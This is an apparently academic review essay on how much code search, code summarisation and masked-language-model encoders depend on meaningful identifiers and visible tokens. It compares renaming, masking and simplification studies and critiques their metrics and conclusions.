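If search models used signals unrelated to meaning, removing the meaningful names from the code should do little harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CLARC* with 1,245 pairs of queries and functions from popular C and C++ projects. They replaced identifiers with neutral placeholders such as "func_a" and "var_b" in one version of the code, and with random names in another. They left the queries intact.

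Language models wrote the queries, with instructions to describe what a function does without using its identifiers. This makes simple word matching ineffective. Blinded raters found these descriptions at least as good as those by experienced engineers, and search results were similar on human-written queries.

CLARC sorts functions by what they depend on. Group 1 uses only the standard library, Group 2 also uses types defined by the project, and Group 3 calls the project's own helper functions. The table gives MRR multiplied by 100 with original, neutral and random names. The Group 3 snippets include the helper functions.

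| Functions | CodeT5+ | OpenAI embedding | Nomic | OASIS | Voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 58.84 → 40.18 → 29.52 | 80.16 → 70.13 → 60.75 | 86.23 → 84.03 → 72.78 | 86.54 → 83.66 → 78.74 | 86.93 → 84.22 → 80.68 |
| Group 2 | 46.67 → 15.67 → 11.27 | 81.66 → 37.14 → 27.55 | 91.61 → 67.65 → 48.23 | 88.30 → 68.91 → 60.19 | 92.10 → 77.18 → 69.43 |
| Group 3 | 17.78 → 5.21 → 5.18 | 78.76 → 29.44 → 28.64 | 64.93 → 34.22 → 26.06 | 63.53 → 36.08 → 30.51 | 85.43 → 58.58 → 61.15 |

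The OpenAI model loses more than half its score in Group 2, falling from 81.66 to 37.14 with neutral names. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on superficial word cues instead of the meaning of the code. The reliance on names is clear in Groups 2 and 3. In Group 1, though, the three strongest models lose less than three points with neutral names, so they must rely mostly on the rest of the code there.

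Calling these cues "superficial" is also questionable, because programmers choose names to tell readers what code does, and a developer searching a codebase would use them too. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored only 14.64 in Group 2 with the original names. The neural models scored much higher, so they must be connecting descriptions to names with related meanings rather than matching exact words, which is a sensible use of salient features.

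The harder groups may also lose information that any reader would need. The language models that generated the queries for Groups 2 and 3 had access to the definitions of the custom types and helper functions. A Group 2 function may not contain enough information for even an expert to match it to such a query once its types are renamed to "class_d". Nobody measured how well developers could search the renamed code.

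### Fine-tuning on renamed code

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeT5+ and OASIS on 5,472 further pairs, using the original, neutral or random names. They report that the gap between original and renamed code persisted whichever names the models were trained on. In their Group 2 results, training CodeT5+ on neutral names raised its MRR on neutral code from 15.67 to 38.66, but its MRR on the original code also rose, to 60.62, leaving a gap of 22 points.

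Group 1 is an exception. The same training raised CodeT5+ to 74.49 on original code and 72.69 on neutral code, cutting the gap from almost 19 points to less than two. Fine-tuning can evidently train a weak model to work without names when the function itself contains enough information.

OASIS had a different problem. After training on neutral names, its Group 2 score on neutral code fell from 68.91 to 53.25, and its score on the original code fell from 88.30 to 75.99. These drops look more like damage to a well-trained model from a small training set than evidence that the gap can't be closed.

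### Searching with code instead of words

Some 2026 systems retrieve code well despite unfamiliar names, at least when the query is also code. *MediaWiki Code2Code Search* (Tosoni, 2026) describes a search tool for 1.29 million functions and other code elements from the software behind Wikipedia. The tool uses a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On queries that implement familiar algorithms with non-standard identifiers, it scored 0.83 on nDCG@10, a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered, while BM25 scored 0.53.

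On textbook algorithms with ordinary names, the scores were 0.90 and 0.82, so unusual names seem to lower the neural tool's score much less than keyword search's. But the two sets of queries were different, rather than the same queries before and after renaming. There were only 27 queries, and three language models graded the results without human judges. Tosoni also notes that the measure compares each system's ordering of its ten results with the best possible ordering of those same ten, so it doesn't penalise a system for missing other relevant code.

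Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026), in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, compared 17 models and tested three of them on rewritten code. A language model first tidied the code and added comments. The team then removed the comments, replaced the identifiers with v1, v2 and so on, or did both. They concluded that the best models are robust to changes in style, comments and identifiers, while weaker models' scores can vary by up to 30 points.

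Some of their own figures qualify that conclusion. CodeXEmbed, one of the strongest models, had an 87% share of correct results among the first 50 in Java with the original code. This rose to 92% when both queries and codebase were tidied and commented, then fell to 72% when the comments were removed. Removing comments and renaming identifiers together gave the worst results of the four kinds of rewriting. But Code Llama, a weaker model for this task, did better on that version than on the original code, probably because the tidying had made the code more uniform.

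Searching with code is easier than searching with English in one respect, because two programs for the same task can share operations, library calls and structure even when their programmers chose entirely different names. An English query has none of these, so names and comments are often its most direct link to the code. The good results on renamed code in these studies are therefore compatible with CLARC's large losses.

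### Masked queries and renamed code

Masking a query removes information about what the user wants, and at some point several snippets become equally good answers. Renaming identifiers in the code leaves the request intact and doesn't change what the program does, though it may hide what the program is for. A perfect reader of code could still match many renamed functions to their queries, but no reader could reliably recover a request after all its content words are masked.

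A high score on masked queries would show that the remaining text is enough to find the code, while CLARC tests how much a model relies on names when the query is complete. Its main test changes the names without retraining the model, so the resulting loss in performance shows that the model relies on them.

Both results could come from the model matching words in the query to function names. For example, a search model might find a function called "readLines" from the query's only unmasked word, "line", but fail to find it from the full query after the function is renamed "func_a". Neither result would then be overinterpretation, because the model would be relying on a salient word in the query and a salient name in the code.

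A test that both masks the queries and replaces the names in the code would help check this. If query fragments work by matching those names, they should become nearly useless once the names are gone. If the model still found the right code from fragments that developers couldn't interpret, ordinary word meanings would no longer explain its success, and a hidden regularity in the dataset would become a much more likely explanation.

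## Code summarisation with most of the code masked

Li and colleagues report that masking up to 80% of the text did little harm to one code summariser and slightly improved another. This is surprising because a summariser has to describe what the code is for, and programmers put much of that information into names. Wang and colleagues showed that search models can lose much of their accuracy without a program's meaningful names, and a summariser should need those names at least as much.

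### Scores at each masking rate

They trained both summarisers, the transformer and CODE-NN, at the same masking rates as the search models. Besides BLEU, they report METEOR and ROUGE-L. METEOR compares single words, gives credit for shared stems and synonyms, and puts most weight on how much of the reference the output covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

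| Model and measure | No masking | 15% masked | 40% masked | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, BLEU | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Transformer, METEOR | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Transformer, ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| CODE-NN, BLEU | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CODE-NN, METEOR | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| CODE-NN, ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The transformer scores higher at 80% masking than with no masking on all three measures, and it does best at 40%. CODE-NN gets steadily worse as masking increases. It loses 28% of its original BLEU score, 41% of its METEOR score and 14% of its ROUGE-L score. Li and colleagues describe these losses as within 10%, which is true only in percentage points. Each model was tested on the dataset from its original publication, so the two models' scores can't be compared.

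As with search, the description of the method leaves open whether code was masked only during training or also when the transformer wrote its summaries. The improvement is easier to explain if the model summarised complete code. Otherwise, the model described code better when it could see only a fifth of it, which would be odd.

Li and colleagues also trained both models on sufficient input subsets and report only a small drop in performance. Because a summary is a sentence rather than a class, it is again unclear which score the subsets had to keep above the threshold. If a model gives each word of a ten-word summary a probability of 0.9, the average per word is 0.9, but the probability of the whole sentence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At a threshold of 0.8, the complete code would pass on the average and fail on the whole-sentence probability.

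In Li and colleagues' example, the search masked the function and class names, and they state that people can't tell what the remaining code does. They didn't test this. They surveyed developers about a masked search query, not masked code.

### What overlap with a comment can show

A wrong summary can get a higher BLEU score than a correct one. For the earlier reference, "returns the largest value in the list", the output "returns the smallest value in the list" describes the opposite function but shares 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 two-word sequences, 2 of 5 three-word sequences and 1 of 4 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.49, higher than the transformer's average at any masking rate, and its ROUGE-L is 0.86. The correct paraphrase "Finds the maximum element of an array" had a BLEU score of zero.

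In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Afrin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared ten automatic measures with human ratings of how well summaries of Python functions covered the content. Three judges rated each summary from 1 to 5. In a regression on all ten measures, a higher single-word BLEU score went with slightly lower odds of a good rating (an odds ratio of 0.82). This suggests that word overlap adds little to what the other measures capture. It doesn't mean that BLEU by itself favours bad summaries, because the measures capture much of the same information. The best predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.98, was a measure that compares the summary directly with the code, without a reference summary.

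The reference may also be wrong, since developers often forget to update a comment after changing the code. Many comments also share stock phrases such as "returns the", which a model can learn without reading the code. Li and colleagues could have measured this effect by masking all the code and scoring the model's output, but they report no such control.

### Shrinking a method until its predicted name changes

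Predicting a method's name from its body is a very short form of summarisation, and a name is easier to check than a sentence. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used this task to test how little code a model needs. Their tool, SIVAND, shrinks the code by delta debugging, the technique that Suneja's team used on vulnerable programs, and accepts a smaller version if the model's prediction stays the same.

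Suppose a program has eight tokens and the model needs only tokens 2 and 7. Neither half keeps the prediction on its own, so the search doubles the number of chunks to four, with two tokens each. It can then drop tokens 3 and 4, followed by 5 and 6. Finally, it splits the remaining four into single tokens and drops tokens 1 and 8.

The search tried about 350 versions of each method on average. The two name-prediction models, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, could process only about 37 of those versions because they require valid syntax.

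SIVAND can also remove single characters instead of tokens. Rabin and colleagues show this on a method from an Android app, which Code2Vec correctly named "onCreate". The table gives the model's probability for that name and what was left of the method's body:

| Step | Score | Body of the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState); setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);` |
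| 4 | 1.0 | `super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);` |
| 7 | 1.0 | `super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s);` |
| 10 | 0.99 | `s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s);` |
| 13 | 0.98 | `s.onCreate(snte); View(s);` |
| 15 | 0.62 | `s.onCreate(snte);(s);` |
| 18 | 0.46 | `s.onCreate(snte);;` |
| 27 | 0.86 | `s.onCreate(e);` |
| 29 | 0.79 | `s.onCreate();` |

By step 10, "super" has shrunk to "s" with almost no drop in the score. A programmer reads "super" as a call to the parent class, but the model evidently didn't need that relationship to predict the name. The score falls sharply at step 15, when the last of "setContentView" disappears. Rabin and colleagues suggest that this happened simply because the code had become irregular. The score's recovery to 0.86 after the stray symbols were removed supports their explanation, although "View" may also have contributed.

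Across 1,000 correctly named methods, SIVAND removed an average of 62% of the tokens for Code2Vec and 61% for Code2Seq. Individual methods shrank by up to 98%. Rabin and colleagues also tested models on finding a variable that a programmer has used by mistake, where the average reduction was 94% for a recurrent network and 89% for a transformer. These percentages count only the tokens that the search was allowed to remove, and it had to keep every occurrence of a variable, so the models could do without almost everything except the names.

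In Carter and colleagues' image experiments, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. That pattern doesn't seem to carry over to code, where inputs could be reduced about as far for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

### Is the surviving call a salient feature?

Rabin and colleagues call these patterns shortcuts and criticise the models for ignoring the function as a whole. They also explain that a developer would predict "onCreate" from the same method, because a call to `super.onCreate` usually appears inside a method of the same name that overrides the parent's version. The last clue left to the model is therefore the same one a programmer would use.

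The final fragment looks like nonsense because SIVAND has removed everything that makes code pleasant to read, but the part that supports the prediction is still legible. The prediction uses very little evidence, yet that evidence is salient, so this isn't overinterpretation in the strict sense. It doesn't fit the loose sense well either, because the convention about overriding methods holds in real programs, not just in one dataset.

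The variable-misuse models also relied on sensible clues. One Python function passed `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`, before `mtime` had a value. The recurrent network needed mainly the faulty call, while the transformer needed mainly the later line that assigns `mtime`. A programmer could use either to explain the bug.

A single fragment is also weak evidence of what the model relies on. Rabin and colleagues reduced a method called "main" in two ways. Removing whole units of syntax left an empty method with a parameter called `args`, which any Java programmer would associate with "main". Removing characters left a call to `Main` instead. The same model made the same prediction from either fragment. To test whether the model relies on the call in the Android example, one could change `super.onCreate` to the name of another method and leave everything else intact. SIVAND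 can't do this because it only removes text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, found that CodeBERT, a pre-trained model, gives the most attention to method signatures (a method's name, parameters and return type) and return statements, and less to loops and branches. Attention to a token doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the team removed 40% of the tokens and fine-tuned the model on what was left. On Java summaries, BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 18.95 to 17.29 when they kept the tokens and statements with the most attention, and to 15.63 when they removed tokens at random. Below half the original length, performance was poor with every selection method. Li and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, improved with 40% of the text masked at random. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that Li's transformer received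 complete code when it generated its summaries.

### Summaries of renamed code

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced only the identifiers in Python programs, without changing what the programs do, then asked four large language models to summarise them without any retraining. One program was a class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and described its rules. After the renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game.

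They used two sources of code: ClassEval, which has classes with long, descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which has solutions to programming competitions. GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference and rated it on a scale that the team converted to 0–100. The table gives the scores before and after renaming:

| Code | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
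| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 80.2.)

Competition code loses little without its variable names because they are uninformative. The median name has about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval. The algorithm itself also often reveals the code's purpose. For example, one function turns a string into a palindrome by taking the characters at matching distances from the two ends and setting both to the smaller one.

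On ClassEval the models clearly rely on names, since only the names changed. But the scores probably overstate how much worse the summaries became. The reference describes the purpose of the original class, so a summary that accurately describes grid updates gets a low score if it doesn't mention Minesweeper. Nobody checked whether programmers could recognise the game in the renamed code. GPT-4o also scored its own summaries, though this can't easily explain why its scores dropped the most of the four models.

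In a separate test, Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, then changed the inputs so that the correct output was different and counted how often a model still gave the old one. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names made of hard-to-distinguish characters and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, while DeepSeek V3 never did it on this benchmark. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a familiar name sometimes triggers a memorised answer, which would help a model on the original inputs. Such a name is meaningful to people, but its link to that particular output is an accident of the benchmark.

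### Signatures without bodies

If names matter this much, a summariser might not need the rest of a method's code. Afrin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CodeT5+, a pre-trained code model with 220 million weights, on function signatures alone. In Python, the signatures contained only 17% of the tokens. On one benchmark, BLEU (out of 100) fell from 2.60 with full code to 2.45 with signatures, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a second benchmark, it rose from 1.74 to 2.43.

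Scores this low mean that even the full-code model's summaries had little in common with the references, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal quality. A more informative example is the function `_get_err_indices(self, coord_name)`, which returns the positions of errors that belong to a given coordinate. From the full code, the model wrote "Get the indices for a specific type of data". From the signature, it wrote "Get the indices for all possible errors", which is closer but misses the restriction to one coordinate.

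Afrin and colleagues also trained the model on syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. In the Python trees, a generic label such as "Name" replaced every identifier. These trees kept 44% of the tokens, far more than the signatures did, but BLEU fell to 1.69 on the first benchmark and 0.58 on the second. The model now described the error function as parsing a source file.

The Java results are harder to interpret. Trees improved BLEU from 6.32 to 8.67 on one benchmark, but the Java trees came from a different parser and may have kept more of the names. The paper also gives two sets of scores for the same Java benchmark. In one, full code scores 6.32 and signatures score 6.23. In the other, full code scores 12.41 and signatures score 8.10, about a third lower.

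Other work suggests why signatures help so much. *Icing on the Cake* (2024), a study of automatic summaries at Ericsson, discusses several cases in which a summariser got a method's action right but not the objects it acted on. In each case, the action was already in the method's name. The study recommends that summaries add something the signature doesn't give. By that standard, a model that paraphrases signatures could be of little use to a developer even if it scored well.

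Method bodies can even make summaries of large inputs worse. *Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (2025) compared three ways to summarise whole modules, including one that removes all method bodies. Of 145 summaries, the only meaningless ones came from models that had received the full code, possibly because the input was so long.

### Obfuscated code and human readers

Obfuscation makes a program harder to read without changing its behaviour, by renaming identifiers or complicating its control flow. Two studies from 2026 tested models on obfuscated code by asking them what a program outputs. This task differs from summarisation because a program's output does not depend on the names in its code.

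Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, found that obfuscation lowered the accuracy of four models by 6 to 12 percentage points on two sets of Java programs. They pooled renaming with three other kinds of obfuscation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of names. One of their examples suggests what names contribute. A model recognised a method called `binomialCoefficient`, applied the formula and gave the right output. Once the team obfuscated the program, the model worked through the loop step by step and reached the same answer. A mathematically trained reader would probably do the same in both cases.

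Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small open models with 50 computer science students on the same 20 functions. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for the two strongest models and the students:

| Version of the code | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | All students | Most experienced students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 45.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
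| Uninformative names | 64.2 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 51.8 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| Tangled control flow | 57.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| Uninformative names and tangled flow | 56.2 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 37.5 |

Uninformative names made almost no difference to these two models or to the students as a whole. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by only two or three. So the models didn't need helpful names on this task, but names still influenced them. As with "great" and "awful" in the restaurant review, replacing the true cue with a false one revealed an influence that removing the true cue had not.

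Le, Nguyen and Nguyen emphasise that the most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, which no model did to a comparable degree. The difference of 15 points may be due to chance, because the published percentages appear to correspond to only 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones.

Tasks that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for models trained to reason step by step, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other models, the correlation was close to zero. Neither study shows how well people summarise renamed code, and the models in both are small or old by current standards.

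### Why masking and renaming seem to disagree

Li and colleagues conclude that summarisers don't need salient names, while the renaming experiments show that models depend on them. The two kinds of experiment differ in what they removed, whether the model could adapt, and how they scored the output.

Random masking removes a lot of text but rarely every occurrence of an important word, because words are often repeated in code. In the team's example for DietCode, their pruning method, a Java method called `readFile` contains ten identifiers that include the word "file". If each has an 80% chance of being masked, at least one survives with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Renaming is more thorough at removing names the programmer chose. Here it would replace six of the ten identifiers and leave only the Java library's `File` and `FileReader`. In the Minesweeper class, the programmer had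 chosen all the names that revealed what the game was, so renaming removed every one. The share of text removed is therefore a poor measure of how much meaning is left. Python signatures keep only 17% of the tokens but most of the useful names, while the trees without names keep 44% of the tokens and none of the useful names.

Li and colleagues retrained their models at each masking rate, whereas Le, Pham and colleagues changed the code given to models trained on ordinary programs. Retraining can teach a model to use other evidence, as fine-tuning on renamed code did for the simplest functions in CLARC, but it can't restore information that has been removed. Afrin and colleagues retrained their model on the nameless Python trees, and the quality of its summaries still fell sharply. If Li's models received complete code at test time, they had all the names available, and the results don't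 conflict.

The scores also err in different directions. BLEU can stay level while a summary loses its meaning, especially if many references use the same phrases. GPT-4o's rating is lower when a summary misses the purpose of the code, even if everything in it is true. This difference alone may explain part of the gap between "almost no loss" and a loss of 29 points.

In Li and colleagues' example of a sufficient subset for summarisation, the function and class names were missing, but the model reportedly still described the code accurately. If this result held up, it would still conflict with the renaming studies. Other identifiers or library calls might have revealed the code's purpose, or the model might have remembered the method from training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to mask only the names in many unseen methods, give people the same fragments, and have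 judges compare each summary with the code instead of an old comment.

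## Language models pre-trained with 80% of tokens masked

Li and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models, GPT, BERT and XLNet, to see whether overinterpretation was limited to software tasks. Scores again changed little between masking rates of 15% and 80%, and the researchers concluded that the models make decisions without salient features. But if the masking happened only in pre-training, the models could read every word of the test sentences, so their scores can't show which words they ignored.

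### GPT, BERT and XLNet on eight tasks

The eight tasks come from GLUE. Li and colleagues give a full table of scores only for XLNet:

| Task | What the model judges | 15% masked | 40% masked | 80% masked | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| RTE | The same, with much less training data | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
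| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

XLNet's average score is 0.886 with 15% of tokens masked, 0.905 with 40% and 0.888 with 80%. The 80% version beats the 15% version on five tasks, ties on one and scores three points lower on each of the other two. There are no error margins, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

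The results for the other two models are harder to follow because Li and colleagues' statements about them can hardly all be true. They write that GPT did best on every task at 15% masking, but also that it improved on most tasks at 40%. They describe BERT's scores at 15% and 40% as almost the same, and its scores at 80% as lower than these but still better than at 15%.

The XLNet table has no row without masking, unlike the tables for code search and summarisation. This suggests that the masking happened in pre-training, where the conventional rate of 15% can serve as the baseline. A test of masked inputs would need an unmasked row, because the natural comparison is with complete sentences.

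The hardware is another reason for doubt, because the team ran all its experiments on a single Nvidia 3090 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Pre-training three such models from scratch at several masking rates would take one card a very long time, so the team may have started from published weights. If so, every version of XLNet had already received the same ordinary pre-training, which alone could explain why their scores are so close.

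### Where the 80% result comes from

Wettig and colleagues had reported earlier in 2022 that BERT could still learn well with 80% of tokens masked. According to the preprint server's record, Li and colleagues' paper has text that overlaps with Wettig and colleagues' paper. The overlap includes the explanation of masked pre-training and its formula, which are worded nearly the same in both.

Wettig's team pre-trained a large BERT-style model, with 354 million weights, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Each run took 23,000 steps, with 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens per step, or about 12 billion tokens in all. The team then fine-tuned and tested the models on complete sentences from each task. As a baseline, it fine-tuned a network of the same design with random starting weights instead of pre-trained ones.

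| Pre-training | Perplexity | MNLI | QNLI | SQuAD (F1) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% masked | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 59.2 |
| 40% masked | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 | 61.0 |
| 80% masked | 1141.4 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 |
| None | – | 61.5 | 60.9 | 10.8 | 11.9 |

A perplexity of 1,141 means that the model was roughly as uncertain about a hidden token as if it were choosing among 1,141 equally likely tokens. It was very bad at restoring the missing text, but after fine-tuning it did far better than the network without pre-training.

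Wettig and colleagues summarise this as keeping 95% of the performance, but that figure includes points that a model can earn without pre-training. A better measure is the share of the benefit of pre-training that survives:

(score at 80% − score without pre-training) / (score at 15% − score without pre-training)

This gives 98% for SQuAD, 90% for QNLI, 85% for MNLI and 57% for CoLA. The team warns that its baseline could be undertrained, so the true shares may be lower, since a stronger baseline would reduce the benefit there was to preserve. Heavy masking evidently harms learning to judge grammar much more than learning to answer questions about a passage.

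The model pre-trained with 80% of tokens masked scored below the one pre-trained with 15% masked on all nine tasks tested. Li and colleagues report the opposite for BERT and don't discuss the disagreement.

Wettig and colleagues suggest that a model trained with 80% of tokens masked can still learn which words tend to occur near each other and at what distance, since a sequence of 128 tokens has about 26 visible ones. They also tested the models' linguistic knowledge by comparing the probabilities they gave to acceptable and unacceptable sentences, masking one token at a time. The model trained with 80% masking kept 90% of the accuracy of the one trained with 15% masking, although it did noticeably worse on some long-distance grammatical relationships.

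### Corruption rate and prediction rate

Li and colleagues describe XLNet at 80% masking as "losing 80% of the input dataset". In masked pre-training, however, the model still learns from the hidden tokens, because it has to predict them. And if the mask changes each time the model processes a text, a token hidden once may be visible the next time.

The masking rate therefore sets both the corruption rate, which is the share of tokens hidden from the model, and the prediction rate, which is the share it has to predict. In a sequence of 100 tokens, a masking rate of 15% gives the model 15 predictions to learn from, each based on 85 visible tokens. A rate of 40% gives it 40 predictions, each based on 60 visible tokens.

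Wettig's team separately varied the corruption rate (the share of tokens hidden) and the prediction rate (the share the model is trained to predict). To predict fewer tokens than it hid, the team left some hidden tokens out of the training objective. To predict more, it copied each text and hid different tokens in each copy. With 20% corruption and 40% prediction, for example, each text appears twice, with a different 20% of its tokens hidden each time.

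| Corruption rate | Prediction rate | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Raising the masking rate from 20% to 40% improves the MNLI score by only 0.4 points because two larger effects partly cancel. Doubling the prediction rate while keeping corruption at 20% adds 1.6 points, and then doubling the corruption rate subtracts 1.2.

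Missing words harm learning, but the extra predictions can make up for it, so accuracy can stay flat as the masking rate rises. At 80%, the extra predictions no longer make up for all of the harm.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The model with 5% corruption was trained on each text eight times, so it also used much more computation. The team had the resources for only one pre-training run per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point are unreliable.

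### Masking rates in newer encoders

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification and search. Developers of newer encoders have tried many masking rates, and their results suggest that the best rate depends on the task and how long the model is trained.

Wettig and colleagues found that larger models worked best with higher masking rates. The best rate was 15% for a model with 51 million weights, 20% for one with 124 million and 40% for the largest. The largest model also learned faster with 40% masking, matching the 15% version on two tasks in about half the training time. When they trained for 125,000 steps instead of 23,000, this advantage mostly disappeared, and the 15% model scored higher on MNLI, 87.5 to 86.6.

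Several teams nevertheless adopted higher rates. *MEXMA* (2024), on a multilingual sentence encoder, reports little difference between rates of 20% and 60%, with 40% giving the best average on a set of classification tasks. In *EuroBERT*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) cited Wettig's team when they chose a rate of 50%, then lowered it to 10% for the last phase of training. The lower rate improved classification but made retrieval worse. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) also lowered the rate while training their multilingual encoder, *mmBERT*. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) did the same for its Icelandic encoders, going from 30% to 15%.

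*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares masking rates from 20% to 50%. Average retrieval scores rose from 74.7 to 77.0 for a model with 210 million weights and from 79.2 to 82.0 for one with a billion. But in one question-answering comparison, the score fell from 65.0 at 20% masking to 61.5 at 30%. *Avey-B* (2026) recommends 20% to 30% after a similar search. Its large model lost about 12 points on MNLI when the rate rose from 20% to 40%, then regained about 8 at 50%, which looks more like unstable training than an effect of masking.

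Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, suspected that earlier studies had confused learning faster with learning better. They trained encoders on one to five trillion tokens, using more for the lower masking rates, until further training no longer improved task scores. For their model with 150 million weights, the results were:

| Masking rate | 6% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (classification) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
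| BEIR (retrieval) | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Lower masking rates were better for classification and higher rates for retrieval at all three model sizes, up to 1.3 billion weights. This contradicts the idea that larger models need more masking. Park and colleagues then mixed sequences masked at 5% and 50% in the same training run, with a separate output layer for each rate. The resulting model scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as good as the models trained at the best single rate for each benchmark.

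Code search is a retrieval task, so CodeBERT's slight improvement at 40% masking may have the same cause if Li's team masked text only during pre-training. The improvement would then be a sign of better vectors, not evidence that the model can do without the query.

Very heavy masking can also make a model worse at retaining knowledge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its developers compared masking rates centred on 80% with rates spread evenly over the whole range in a late stage of training. Both versions did about equally well on most benchmarks, but the version trained with rates centred on 80% scored 0.280 on MMLU, barely above guessing, compared with 0.416 for the other.

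### Complete sentences at test time

All of these studies vary the input a model gets during pre-training, but none shows which words the finished model uses. Suppose two copies of BERT, one pre-trained with 15% of tokens masked and the other with 80%, both classify the complete sentence "The film was awful" as negative. Both could be relying entirely on "awful". Equal scores would show only that either kind of pre-training was good enough for the task.

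A study by Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, shows how much the stage matters. They worked with the same eight tasks and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They deleted all words of one type, such as nouns, from the fine-tuning data, from the test data or from both. These are some of the scores:

| Task and deleted words | Nothing deleted | Fine-tuning only | Test only | Both |
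|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, nouns | 92.6 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| MNLI, nouns | 87.9 | 85.6 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| SST-2, nouns | 94.6 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| CoLA, verbs | 64.1 | 23.3 | 4.3 | 20.2 |

On QNLI, a model fine-tuned without nouns lost only 3.5 points when tested on complete sentences. A normally fine-tuned model lost 21.6 points when nouns were removed at test time. The second result shows that nouns matter a great deal, even if some of the loss comes from the strangeness of sentences without nouns. The first result alone could suggest that they hardly matter. The same team had found a similar pattern for BERT on MNLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), where deleting nouns lowered the score by 3.0 points when done in fine-tuning and by 13.9 points when done at test time.

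Because scores stayed high, Talman and colleagues conclude that most of these tasks don't require a model to understand the sentences. They may be right, but many of the fragments still contain salient words. One negative review became "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is nonsense as a sentence but obviously negative. In 76% of the noun-free MRPC pairs that RoBERTa judged correctly, the two sentences still shared a word or a synonym.

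RoBERTa could also predict some of the missing words. When one noun in an MRPC sentence was masked, the model restored it 34.1% of the time, falling to 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too.

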